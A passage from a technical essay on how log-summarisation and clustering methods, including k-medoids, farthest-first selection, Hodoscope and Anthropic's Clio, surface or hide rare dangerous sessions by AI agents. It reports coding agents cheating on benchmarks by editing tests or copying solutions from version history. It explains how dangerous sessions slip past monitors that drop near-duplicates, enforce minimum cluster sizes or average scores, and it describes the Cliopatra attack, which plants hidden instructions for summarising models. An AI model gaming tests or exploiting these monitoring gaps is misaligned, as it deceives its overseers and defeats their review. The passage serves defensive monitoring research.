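The operator can also choose more medoids than there are ordinary types, but it is hard to know how many. A common approach is to add medoids until the total distance stops falling by much. In the example log, the 45th medoid lowers the total by 6,670, the 46th by 1,110 and the 47th by 10, so an operator looking for the end of the large drops would stop at 45. The average silhouette, which measures how well sessions fit their groups, favours 46, but it rises only from 0.747 to 0.750 if all ten dangerous sessions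 were in the same ordinary group with 45 medoids. A difference that small could easily be missed in a real log. It is safer to go well past the point where the total stops falling by much and accept some near-duplicate medoids.

Narrowing the log before choosing medoids helps the most. Suppose a search for sessions that sent data outside the company keeps all ten dangerous sessions and 190 ordinary ones, 38 from each of five types. The dangerous sessions then make up 5% of the collection, and the operator reaches them with the sixth medoid instead of the 46th.

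If the operator can narrow the log to one type of task, even a single dangerous session can become a medoid. Among 222 ordinary bug fixes, choosing a session at distance 120 from the first medoid as the second reduces the total distance by 120, while choosing another bug fix reduces it by 10. This works only if the search that narrows the log keeps the dangerous sessions. A filter for outgoing data, for example, would miss an agent that wiped a company's records without sending anything out.

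### Dangerous sessions that look ordinary

So far the dangerous sessions have been at a distance of 120 from all other sessions. But the access key theft is at a distance of at most 12 from an ordinary bug fix, which is within the radius of 14.

Once the summary contains such a bug fix, the coverage procedure drops the theft as a near-duplicate. The theft still counts as covered, so the summary can meet even a 100% coverage target without containing any sign of it.

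K-medoids has no fixed radius, but it can't separate the theft either. Suppose ten thefts replace ten of the bug fixes, and each is at distance 10 from the other bug fixes, the same as the distance between ordinary ones. After the first 45 medoids, each further medoid reduces the total distance by exactly 10, whether or not it is a theft, so the additional medoids are no better than a random sample at finding thefts. A theft at distance 12 from the others would reduce the total by 12 and be chosen next, but only because all other distances within a type are exactly 10. In a real log, distances between bug fixes vary, so 12 would not stand out.

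If a purchase of explosive precursors has the same labels as a purchase of garden supplies, giving it its own medoid doesn't reduce the total distance between sessions and their medoids, however many medoids the operator allows. Someone might still see it by chance if the algorithm chose that session to represent all the purchases.

### Unusual runs that researchers leave out

All these calculations assume that the dangerous sessions are still in the collection when selection starts. In published work on agents, researchers often leave out unusual runs, usually for good reasons.

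In the access-control example from *Semantic Feature Analysis*, the agent was told to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted", which leaves unclear whether either condition alone is enough. The researchers asked it 100 times whether to admit a test user who was authorised but untrusted, and got 98 valid runs. The clustering separated three single runs, which the researchers then "treated as negligible", so these runs were lost through that decision rather than through the clustering.

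The paper gives no reason, but a fairly clear one is that the next step asks a model what distinguishes the clusters, using 20 runs from each, and a single run provides little to compare. The aim was also to fix an ambiguous instruction, and the split between 58 runs and 37 was enough to show the ambiguity. For a security reviewer, three runs in 98 would be a high rate, about thirty times the one in a thousand assumed here.

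The paper's main experiments skip this clustering and use each benchmark's pass or fail marks. The researchers deliberately kept tasks on which every run had failed, which would have been dropped if they had chosen only the tasks with the most mixed results. When they tried that selection, test scores fell by an average of 3.7 points across four benchmarks, so leaving out uniform cases hurt even ordinary performance.

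Zhao and colleagues excluded combinations of model, task and software with fewer than ten trajectories. This removed 138 of 1,153 combinations but only 520 trajectories, or 0.24% of those that had passed the earlier checks. These combinations had few trajectories because few people had run them, so the rule didn't selectively remove odd behaviour. The rule also suits the study's purpose, since an average over three or four runs is a weak basis for describing a model's lasting traits.

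A later step excludes rare behaviour more directly. Zhao and colleagues split the trajectories for each model and task into two random halves, and kept a feature only if its averages in the two halves agreed closely. Of 318 features, 179 passed. The test is meant to remove features whose averages depend on a few influential runs, and an act that occurs in one run in thirty can appear in only one half. This is sensible for a study of personality, just as a psychologist wouldn't call someone aggressive because of one outburst. Keren and colleagues chose medoids for their benchmark for a similar reason.

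An operator who uses these methods for a safety review can keep the filters and still check the sessions they remove. Zhao and colleagues recorded the reason for every exclusion. With a similar record, a reviewer could read the discarded sessions separately, starting with those dropped for being unusual.

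## Which selection rules bring rare sessions forward?

K-medoids picks a dangerous session only 46th because it minimises the total distance, and ten such sessions add little to a total over 10,000 sessions. Other rules use the same distances and labels but are designed for different aims, and several of them pick a dangerous session first or nearly first from the example log. But they also pick unusual harmless sessions early, and how well they work depends largely on how many of those the log contains.

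### Farthest-first selection

The general version of the fire-station problem is the k-centre problem, which asks for the set M of k sessions that minimises the largest distance from any session to its nearest chosen one:

max_x min_{m ∈ M} d(x, m)

This formula uses a maximum where k-medoids uses a sum. *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* (Gonzalez, 1985) gives a simple method. It starts with any session, then repeatedly adds the session farthest from its nearest chosen session until there are k.

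In the example log, the first session chosen is almost certainly an ordinary one. The ten dangerous sessions are farthest from it, at a distance of 120, so the method chooses one of them second. The other nine are then only 10 from a chosen session, so the method next chooses from the ordinary types, which are 40 away.

| Sessions chosen | Largest distance, farthest-first | Largest distance, k-medoids | Total distance, farthest-first | Total distance, k-medoids |
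|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 393,020 | 387,460 |
| 45 | 40 | 120 | 106,210 | 100,650 |
| 46 | 10 | 10 | 99,540 | 99,540 |

Bringing a dangerous session forward from 46th to second raises the total distance only slightly here, by 1.4% with two sessions and 5.5% with 45.

The k-centre problem is NP-hard too, but Gonzalez proves that this method's largest distance is at most twice the best possible. Suppose the method has chosen k sessions, and the farthest remaining session is at distance h from the nearest of them. The largest distance never grows as sessions are added, so each chosen session was at least h from all the earlier ones. The k chosen sessions and the farthest remaining one are therefore k + 1 sessions that all lie at least h apart. For any choice of k representatives, two of these k + 1 sessions must share a nearest representative, and by the triangle inequality at least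 one of the two is h/2 or more away from it. The largest distance is therefore at least h/2 for any choice of k sessions.

Gonzalez's algorithm can fall short of the best result in simple cases. In *k-Center Clustering and Gonzalez's Algorithm*, Mount (2025) gives the example of points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 12. Starting at 0, the algorithm picks 0, 12 and 6. The largest distance from any point to its nearest pick is then 3, compared with 2 if the picks were 2, 6 and 10.

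Farthest-first selection also needs little computation. It compares each chosen session with all the others, so choosing 50 from a million takes about 50 million comparisons, no more than a full distance table for 10,000 sessions. An operator can therefore run it on the whole log instead of a sample.

Farthest-first selection is weak when a log contains many isolated sessions. If the example log also had 60 harmless one-off failures, each at a distance of 130 from every other session, farthest-first selection would pick all 60 before reaching a dangerous session on its 62nd pick. K-medoids would still pick a dangerous session 46th, because making a single failure a medoid reduces the total distance by only 130.

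Real agent logs seem to contain plenty of such points. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) collected over 63,000 actions by coding agents on three benchmarks where some agents had cheated, for example by editing the tests or copying the solution from the project's version history. It measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach one that was clearly cheating. Choosing by distance alone, with farthest-first selection, was slower than reading at random on all three benchmarks, taking an average of 11, 149 and 40 actions compared with 6, 91 and 29. However, the results varied a lot between repeats, and the distances came from a two-dimensional map of the actions, which distorts them.

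### Distance to the nearest representative

An operator who already has a summary can use it to look for sessions it leaves out. TraMineR's selection function returns each sequence's distance to its nearest representative, so the operator can rank sessions by that distance without comparing any more sequences. This can work even if the summary is poor. In the example log, the 12 representatives that meet the default coverage target leave 7,326 ordinary sessions at distance 40, but the ten dangerous sessions are at distance 120 and rank as the top ten.

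Ranking by distance to the centre of the log also puts rare sessions first. It differs from ranking by distance to the nearest representative in how it treats uncommon legitimate work, which may be far from the centre but close to a representative of its own.

Unlike farthest-first selection, this ranking doesn't change as the reviewer works through it, so near-duplicates stay together. Suppose 300 harmless sessions end in the same crash and lie 130 from everything else. They would fill the first 300 places in this ranking. Farthest-first selection would take one crash, skip the other 299 and pick a dangerous session third. But it would show only one of the ten dangerous sessions, and the reviewer wouldn't learn about the other nine. It makes sense to combine the two by choosing sessions farthest-first and reporting how many others lie within the radius of each.

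Neither rule helps with the access key theft, which is too close to ordinary bug fixes.

### Low density and low likelihood

An analyst can find unusual sequences by reversing the order of the scores that Gabadinho and colleagues use to find typical ones. Reversing the density order puts dangerous sessions before ordinary ones, because the dangerous sessions have far fewer neighbours. An isolated crash has no neighbours, so it comes even earlier. The rule also gets worse as a danger spreads. If an exploit spread to 300 similar sessions, each would score 300, more than any ordinary type, and they would come last.

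By contrast, correcting likelihood for length makes E the least likely of the five short coding sessions, which agrees with the distances. Its −log P per transition is 1.15 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.77 for D.

Likelihood's advantage is that one rare step can count for a lot. Changing a step adds at most 2 to a distance of up to 140. In −log P, a transition with probability one half adds 0.7, while one with probability 1 in 100,000 adds 11.5. A 70-step session of only the first kind totals about 48, and replacing one transition with the rare kind raises the total to about 59. Whether that stands out depends on how much ordinary sessions vary. If their totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, about 150 of the 9,990 ordinary sessions would be at least as high.

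Ranking sessions by their single least likely transition avoids this noise. But the log has 690,000 transitions, and any harmless one that happened only once can also put its session near the top. The rare step also still needs its own label.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples rarely convey a complex collection by themselves. Their method, MMD-critic, shows people a set of typical cases, or prototypes, together with "criticisms", the cases that the prototypes represent worst. It uses a similarity k(x, y), which is high for cases that are close together. After choosing m prototypes z to match the whole collection as closely as possible, it calculates for each remaining case x

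f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

f(x) is the average similarity of x to all n cases minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The prototypes give too little weight to cases like x when f(x) is far above zero, and too much when it is far below. The criticisms are the cases where f is farthest from zero in either direction, chosen with an added term that favours criticisms unlike one another.

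In the example log, suppose similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. With 45 prototypes, one per ordinary type, f is 222/10,000 − 1/45, or about −0.00002, for an ordinary session and 10/10,000 = 0.001 for a dangerous one, so the first criticism is a dangerous session. With 40 prototypes, f for an ordinary session is −0.0028 if its type has a prototype and 0.0222 if it doesn't, and both are farther from zero than 0.001. The added term allows only one criticism per group, so a dangerous session comes 46th, as it did with k-medoids. The distance of 120 has no effect, because f is the difference between a group's share of the log and its share of the prototypes, and a group that makes up a thousandth of the log can't be underrepresented by more than a thousandth.

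Kim and colleagues tested whether criticisms help people understand a collection. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in slides with the same title as the paper. Four participants each answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice. Each question showed pictures of six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new picture belonged to.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
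|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 pictures of each group | 56% | 1.86 |

People were slowest when they saw all the pictures, and hardly more accurate than when they saw a few random ones, which is encouraging for summaries in general. The benefit of adding criticisms is much less certain, because only four people took part and the standard deviations were 20 and 41 percentage points for a difference of 12.5. In a later test, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) found slightly lower accuracy when people saw MMD-critic's criticisms as well as its prototypes (50.6%) than when they saw only the prototypes (53.2%). With a different method of choosing both, adding criticisms raised accuracy from 55.0% to 57.1%.

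These studies measured how well people learned to recognise ordinary groups, which is a different skill from noticing one dangerous case. Kim and colleagues list a human-participant comparison with outlier detection as future work.

### Asking a person for labels

Unlike the rules described so far, rare-category detection uses a person's answers about the selected items to choose which items to show next. *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) developed it for astronomers searching sky surveys. In the paper's example, known theories explain 99.9% of the objects. Of the remaining anomalies, 99% are "boring", such as satellite trails and camera faults, and only 1% deserve a closer look.

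Their procedure fits a statistical model to the data, shows an expert a few dozen records, and asks which category each belongs to. The expert can create new categories while labeling. The procedure then refits the model with these labels and chooses the next records to show. A reviewer of agent logs could label sessions "crash", "test traffic" or "new customer's odd format" in the same way.

Showing the expert the least likely records worked badly. In one illustration, 2,000 points form a large X and 100 points form a small, dense circle beside its arms. The least likely points are at the tips of the X, and the expert would have to label nearly all of them before reaching the circle, because the circle's points aren't unlikely in the data as a whole. Pelleg and Moore therefore select the records that fit worst within each component of the model, which is roughly a group found in the data.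 With this method, the expert would have to label 250 objects from a survey of 1.4 million before seeing one of the 24 in the smallest class, compared with about 58,000 on average with random selection. On a noisy dataset about abalone, though, random selection did best in the long run.

*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) instead describes a method that looks for abrupt changes in density. It counts the neighbours of each record within a small radius and picks the record whose count most exceeds that of a nearby record. If the expert labels that record ordinary, the method widens the area of comparison and tries again. In a test with 1,000 common cases and 10 rare ones, it needed 3 labels to find a rare case, while Pelleg and Moore's method needed 35 and random selection needed 101.

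Comparing the density around a session with the density around its neighbours can find groups that the distance-based rules miss. Suppose bug fixes vary so much that each has only one or two others within a distance of 4, but ten agents have copied the same shortcut and their sessions are nearly identical. These ten sessions may lie in the middle of the bug fixes, where no ranking by distance would pick them out, but their density is several times that of their neighbours. A scheduled job that repeats the same harmless task would produce the same pattern, so the reviewer's labels are still needed.

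The method requires an estimate of how common the rare class is, although errors of up to 20% did little harm. It also assumes that the rare class is compact and the common cases around it are spread smoothly. The example log violates the smoothness assumption because its ordinary sessions form groups denser than the dangerous one. Once the area of comparison reached 120, the method would pick ordinary sessions, which have 222 neighbours, compared with 10 for the dangerous sessions.

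### What false alarms cost

So far, the example log has had no ordinary sessions as strange as the dangerous ones. If 100 ordinary sessions were just as strange because of crashes or odd formats, a reviewer would have to read 110 sessions to find the ten dangerous ones, a precision of 9%. Random reading has a precision of 0.1%, so 110 random sessions would contain 0.11 dangerous ones on average. The ranking therefore finds about 90 times as many dangerous sessions as random reading does, even though ten of every eleven sessions it brings forward are false alarms.

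The advantage shrinks as the number of harmless but unusual sessions grows. The table assumes that the reviewer can read 50 sessions and takes the unusual ones in random order.

| Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions equally far out | Precision | Chance of at least one dangerous session in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

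The middle row matches Pelleg and Moore's ratio of 99 boring anomalies to each useful one. The last row could represent a log of a million sessions in which 1% are odd. That rate doesn't seem high for software that thousands of customers have each configured differently.

A reviewer can read fewer sessions if the odd ones fall into a few kinds. For example, if the first row's 100 harmless sessions come from five sorts of crash, the reviewer can read one of each and set the rest aside. This doesn't work if each session is odd in its own way.

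A rule that selects unusual sessions will bring forward mostly harmless ones and miss the many dangerous ones that look ordinary. An agent that skips a required identity check, for example, may leave a log that looks like any other. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that such omissions barely change the shape of a run. Dangerous behavior can also become common. After the maintainers of one benchmark in Zhong and colleagues' study stopped agents from reading old versions of the code, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Most of its earlier successes had apparently come from copying, so a search for unusual successes would have found the ones that didn't involve copying.

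### Comparing two groups of sessions

This cheating was normal for MiniMax-M2.5 but unusual compared with the other models' behavior. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, uses this kind of contrast to select actions. A language model first describes each action in a couple of short lines, leaving out program-specific details. Hodoscope embeds these descriptions, places them on a two-dimensional map, and estimates how densely each group of runs fills each part of the map. It then applies a version of farthest-first selection that multiplies each distance by a weight, which is higher where the group under review is denser than the others.

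With this weight, the reviewer reached the first clear case of cheating after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 11, 149 and 40 using distance alone. One of these cases was the previously unreported flaw that had inflated MiniMax-M2.5's score. A standard clustering method that flags actions unlike those of the comparison group needed 4, 20 and 87 actions, even though Zhong and colleagues tuned its main setting on the correct answers.

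An operator could compare this week with last week, or a new model version with the old one, but the comparison would not reveal a danger that is equally common in both groups. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The cheating was fairly common in their data, at 1.1% of actions on the benchmark where random reading took 91 actions to find a case. That is over ten times the share of dangerous sessions in the example log.

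### Tests on agents' trajectories

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of anomaly detectors for agents. It tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions taken by teams of agents solving escape-room puzzles. The puzzles were built from small tasks with known answers, so software could label every action correct or incorrect. About 20% were incorrect. The score is again the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one.

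| What the detector learned from | Best score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the incorrect actions | 0.80 |
| Full labels | 0.88 |

If these scores carried over to the example log, a detector scoring 0.60 would rank about 4,000 ordinary sessions above the average dangerous one, and a detector scoring 0.88 would rank about 1,200 above it. Serious mistakes were not reliably easier to spot. Detectors without examples of incorrect actions were often worse at spotting mistakes that ruined a puzzle than mistakes that didn't.

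Results have been better in other tests, which used easier material. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal and half with an inserted error, such as a wrong tool call or a pointless loop. General-purpose models struggled to identify the faulty ones, and a small model trained for the task did better. But an even split makes any detector look more useful than it would be in practice. A detector that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has a precision of 90% on such a dataset, but only 0.9% when one session in a thousand is bad.

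*Trajectory Guard* (2026) also reports high scores on synthetic data, and finds that classic detectors trained without labels miss differences in meaning between trajectories. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions an earlier classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign traces. At that rate, the example log would produce about 6,700 false alarms. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) tested detectors on runs from two multi-agent systems, and the few anomalies the detectors missed closely resembled normal behaviour.

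Most of these tests count errors and inefficiency as anomalies, and few of those are dangerous. Still, the results suggest that looking for unusual behaviour works much better when someone supplies examples of what to look for.

### Ranking by harm

If each session already has a score for potential harm, the operator can rank sessions by that score or use it in place of typicality in the procedure of Gabadinho and colleagues, which then starts with the highest-scoring session. The operator should set the number of representatives rather than the coverage, because with a coverage target the procedure may stop early or run far down the list.

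The procedure now keeps the access key theft and drops the ordinary bug fix as a near-duplicate. A chart might then show the theft as the representative of more than 200 sessions, so the operator should label it clearly. The procedure would also drop a second theft within the radius, even if it involved different keys and a different customer. For serious harms, it is safer to turn off near-duplicate removal and read every high-scoring session.

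The operator can also keep an ordinary summary and give dangerous sessions more weight. In k-medoids, counting each dangerous session seven times is enough to move the group from 46th place to second. The density score needs a weight of 23, because the ten dangerous sessions must outweigh 222 sessions.

All this depends on the scorer. Zhong and colleagues showed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, an action in which an agent searched a project's version history for the solution. The model rated the action as routine, and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Models can do well when instructed to look for cheating. On one of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In the example log, the same rates would give about nine dangerous sessions and 500 false alarms, a precision of 1.7%. Adding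 six examples of cheating to GPT-5.4-mini's instructions lowered its detection rate from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it then looked too narrowly for those patterns. A weaker model, GPT-4.1, improved from 36% to 44%. Subtler problems are harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a test of five models with five kinds of instructions, in which no combination scored above 0.65 at detecting runs that only appeared to succeed.

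Scoring is also expensive. Ma and colleagues found that detectors based on language models cost about a hundred times as much as conventional ones. An operator might therefore use a cheap rule to choose which sessions a model scores, but that rule would probably not select a theft that looks like a bug fix.

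## How do systems that summarise assistant logs treat rare sessions?

Anthropic's Clio, the tool that exposed a network of automated spam accounts, uses a small model to cheaply read every conversation in a large sample. *Clio* estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for this reading. The model therefore reads the rare sessions too, but whether a person learns of them depends on what the system does with the model's notes.

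The system dates from December 2024 and is still in use under a new name, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it for their own studies. Each team analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them.

### From conversations to labelled clusters

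Clio first extracts several attributes from each conversation. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small model generates the others, such as a description of what the user asked for and a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. The descriptions are at most two sentences long and omit names and other identifying details. An embedding model then converts one of them, such as the description of the user's request, into 768 numbers.

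Next, Clio sorts the embedded answers into clusters by k-means. This standard method looks for the k centres c₁, …, c_k that minimise the total squared distance from each answer x to its nearest centre:

Σ_x min_j ‖x − c_j‖²

There can be thousands of clusters. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, then names and describes the cluster. The outside summaries help the model choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from similar ones.

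The model also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It groups neighbouring clusters into batches of about 40, proposes broader categories for each batch, removes duplicates, and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. It then renames the categories to match what they now contain, and repeats the process until the top level has few enough categories. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy.

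### How this differs from medoids

K-means and k-medoids both assign each session to the nearest of k centres, and both give a group its own centre only if this sufficiently lowers the total distance (squared distance in k-means) between sessions and their centres. But a k-means centre is an average of embeddings, so an analyst cannot open it as a session. Most analysts see only a cluster's written label, though authorised staff can also open representative examples from the cluster, which is closer to a medoid summary.

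Squaring the distances gives remote groups more weight. To see how much, treat the distances in the example log of 10,000 sessions as straight-line distances between embeddings. The log has 46 groups (45 ordinary types and the ten dangerous sessions), so with 45 clusters k-means has to merge two of them. Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ sessions whose centres are L apart raises the total by

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · L²

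For two ordinary types, L² is about 1,500, a little less than 40² because some of the distance between sessions comes from the spread within each type. The increase is 111 × 1,500, or about 167,000. For the dangerous group and an ordinary type, L² is about 14,300 and the increase is about 137,000. The dangerous sessions therefore end up in an ordinary cluster, as they did with k-medoids, but by a much smaller margin. Thirteen dangerous sessions would be enough to form their own cluster, compared with 61 under k-medoids.

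The merged cluster has 232 members, ten of them dangerous. A random sample of 50 would include about two of the ten, so the labelling model would probably read about them. However, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

Other instructions, however, slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that labels tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster. The two dangerous summaries might therefore influence the label. If they did, the analyst still couldn't tell from the label whether two conversations or two hundred were dangerous, and Anthropic advises against using these clusters to judge how common a harm is.

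A lone dangerous session is less likely to affect the label. In a cluster of 1,000 sessions, the sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

### Small clusters disappear

Clio usually makes clusters small enough that a rare group of sessions gets its own. The cost estimate in *Clio* assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, the example log would have 100 clusters, and k-means would put the ten dangerous sessions in a separate one.

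In an ordinary run, Clio would delete that cluster. It keeps a cluster only if the number of conversations and the number of accounts both exceed a minimum. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that every insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

Suppose Clio reports only clusters of at least 50 conversations, and the sample holds 250,000. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 appears about 250 times and can be reported. At one in 10,000 it appears about 25 times, and Clio drops it even if the clustering is perfect. A sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations, enough to meet the minimum. But if one person makes 200 attempts to obtain a weapon, a larger sample would not help, because all 200 come from the same account and Clio requires a cluster to include multiple accounts.

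*Clio* acknowledges that its system is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and gives a single case of extreme misuse as an example.

Some undersized clusters are merged with others instead of being dropped. According to Anthropic, a published cluster may therefore combine different activities, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for a cover letter and then for help tracking a former partner, the second request may not appear in the results.

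A reader can occasionally work out a suppressed result by subtraction. If a published cluster has 100 conversations, with 70% rated low for frustration and 29% rated medium, the remaining conversation must be rated high. This works only when every conversation falls into one of a few fixed categories, and it shows only that such a conversation exists.

### What safety staff see

Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the usual minimum cluster sizes, and they can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. Only a small number of people have access to the results.

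Besides the spam network, these runs found many accounts using one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed some of the prompts because of their wording, but Clio grouped them because their meaning was similar. These cases are good evidence that Clio can find coordinated activity that looks harmless one conversation at a time. They are much weaker evidence that it finds small groups once the minimum is removed, because the spam and role-play clusters were large and the resellers generated a lot of traffic.

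Staff can also narrow the log before clustering it, which was the most effective remedy for k-medoids too. Before the 2024 American elections, a model identified conversations that had anything to do with politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most clusters were benign, but some led to further runs, manual review and the removal of accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules forbid.

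In another study, Anthropic used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. For each cluster in a sample of 500,000 conversations, it compared the average concern score with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but they differed in some cases. For example, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of explicit material.

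Averaging by cluster hides single cases, though. If 99 conversations score 1 and one scores 5, the average is 1.04. *Clio* leaves clusters below 1.75 out of its chart of this comparison to keep it legible. A cluster of ones and fives would reach that level only if at least 19 of every 100 conversations scored 5. Someone with access to the individual scores could instead read the conversations that scored 5, which amounts to ranking by harm.

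### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

The main test of Clio used 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Anthropic's researchers chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning, and a model invented narrower topics and wrote the conversations. Clio clustered the conversations without being given the subjects, then assigned each cluster to whichever of the 20 fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. Accuracy may have been lower partly because some subjects overlapped and the model tended to avoid writing about others.

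These results support using Clio to find out what people mostly talk about. They provide almost no information about rare sessions, since the subjects in the first set averaged 970 conversations each. If one more subject had made up a thousandth of the set, or about 19 conversations, Clio could have misplaced all of them and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The test also didn't check whether a reader of the labels would notice one dangerous conversation in an otherwise ordinary cluster.

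Anthropic's staff also checked individual steps by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests, though usually not the most harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 would contain about 30 conversations that its label doesn't describe, and a dangerous one could easily be among them.

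Anthropic has since pointed out that these accuracy figures apply only to summaries of a conversation's topic. The original study didn't validate judgements of how the model behaved, which is what an operator of agents would most want to know.

### Why companies hide small clusters

Minimum cluster sizes protect users, because a description of a very small group can identify the people in it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured one form of this risk by planting made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting representative examples. Planted strings appeared word for word in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

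A medoid summary carries the same risk, because anyone who opens the real sessions behind it can read whatever the users wrote.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed text that looked like contact details or planted strings. This reduced the leaks to zero but also hid 22 of the 54 clusters. Those 22 held only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they were small. A minimum size can therefore hide two fifths of the topics while hiding few of the conversations, and rare activity is concentrated in the hidden topics. Because Mehta applied both measures together, and the second targeted the patterns that the test had planted, the experiment doesn't show how much protection the minimum size gave by itself.

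A minimum cluster size can also fail if the members of a cluster aren't separate people. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *Cliopatra*, used the rule to extract medical histories. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker writes a chat with these details and hidden instructions for the models that summarise and label it. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. If the victim's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a label that reveals the disease. Otherwise the cluster is too small and Clio doesn't publish it.

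The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, targeting 100 synthetic medical chats mixed with 1,000 real chats on other subjects. In the most vulnerable setup, which used Qwen models, the attacker extracted the medical history from 65% of the targets, almost always correctly. With Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known details. In one round of tests, Clio's last safeguard, a model that checks labels for private information, flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease.

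The attack gets harder as the log grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms and abstained unless the label contained an answer, the success rate with Claude models fell from 26% at 1,000 chats to 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Anthropic considers such planting impractical on its real system, because an attacker doesn't know the sampling period in advance and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling from a huge amount of traffic. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 studies, and the team couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's details beforehand.

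The Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This exposed no user, but as a precaution Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. Published summaries will then contain even less about rare behaviour.

### Formal guarantees and fixed labels

Google researchers have built a version of Clio whose protection doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. If x and x′ are logs that differ by one conversation, then for any set of possible outputs E, the system M must satisfy

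P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the operator chooses. The system achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords.

This guarantee conflicts with finding a single dangerous session. Suppose a summary that mentions explosives would appear by chance once in 1,000 runs. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding a real conversation about explosives can raise that to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With ten such conversations, the limit on the increase is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out detection. But Urania also skips clusters whose size falls below a threshold after noise is added, and it writes its descriptions from a list of about 200 keywords, which might not include one for a new kind of danger.

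Annamalai and colleagues describe similar systems at other companies. Much like Clio, Microsoft's system for health conversations removes personal details, summarises the conversations, groups them into clusters and names the clusters. Google's ATLAS removes personal details and writes summaries that help assign conversations to categories. OpenAI passes conversations through five classifiers, each with a fixed set of up to 333 labels, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

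With fixed labels, the operator can count a known danger exactly, even if it is very rare, as long as nobody applies the minimum internally. An unforeseen danger must go under an existing label. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests adding an "other" category and asking the model to explain each use of it. A reviewer could then look there for new patterns. The paper also recommends using several models as judges to identify cases that are hard to classify.

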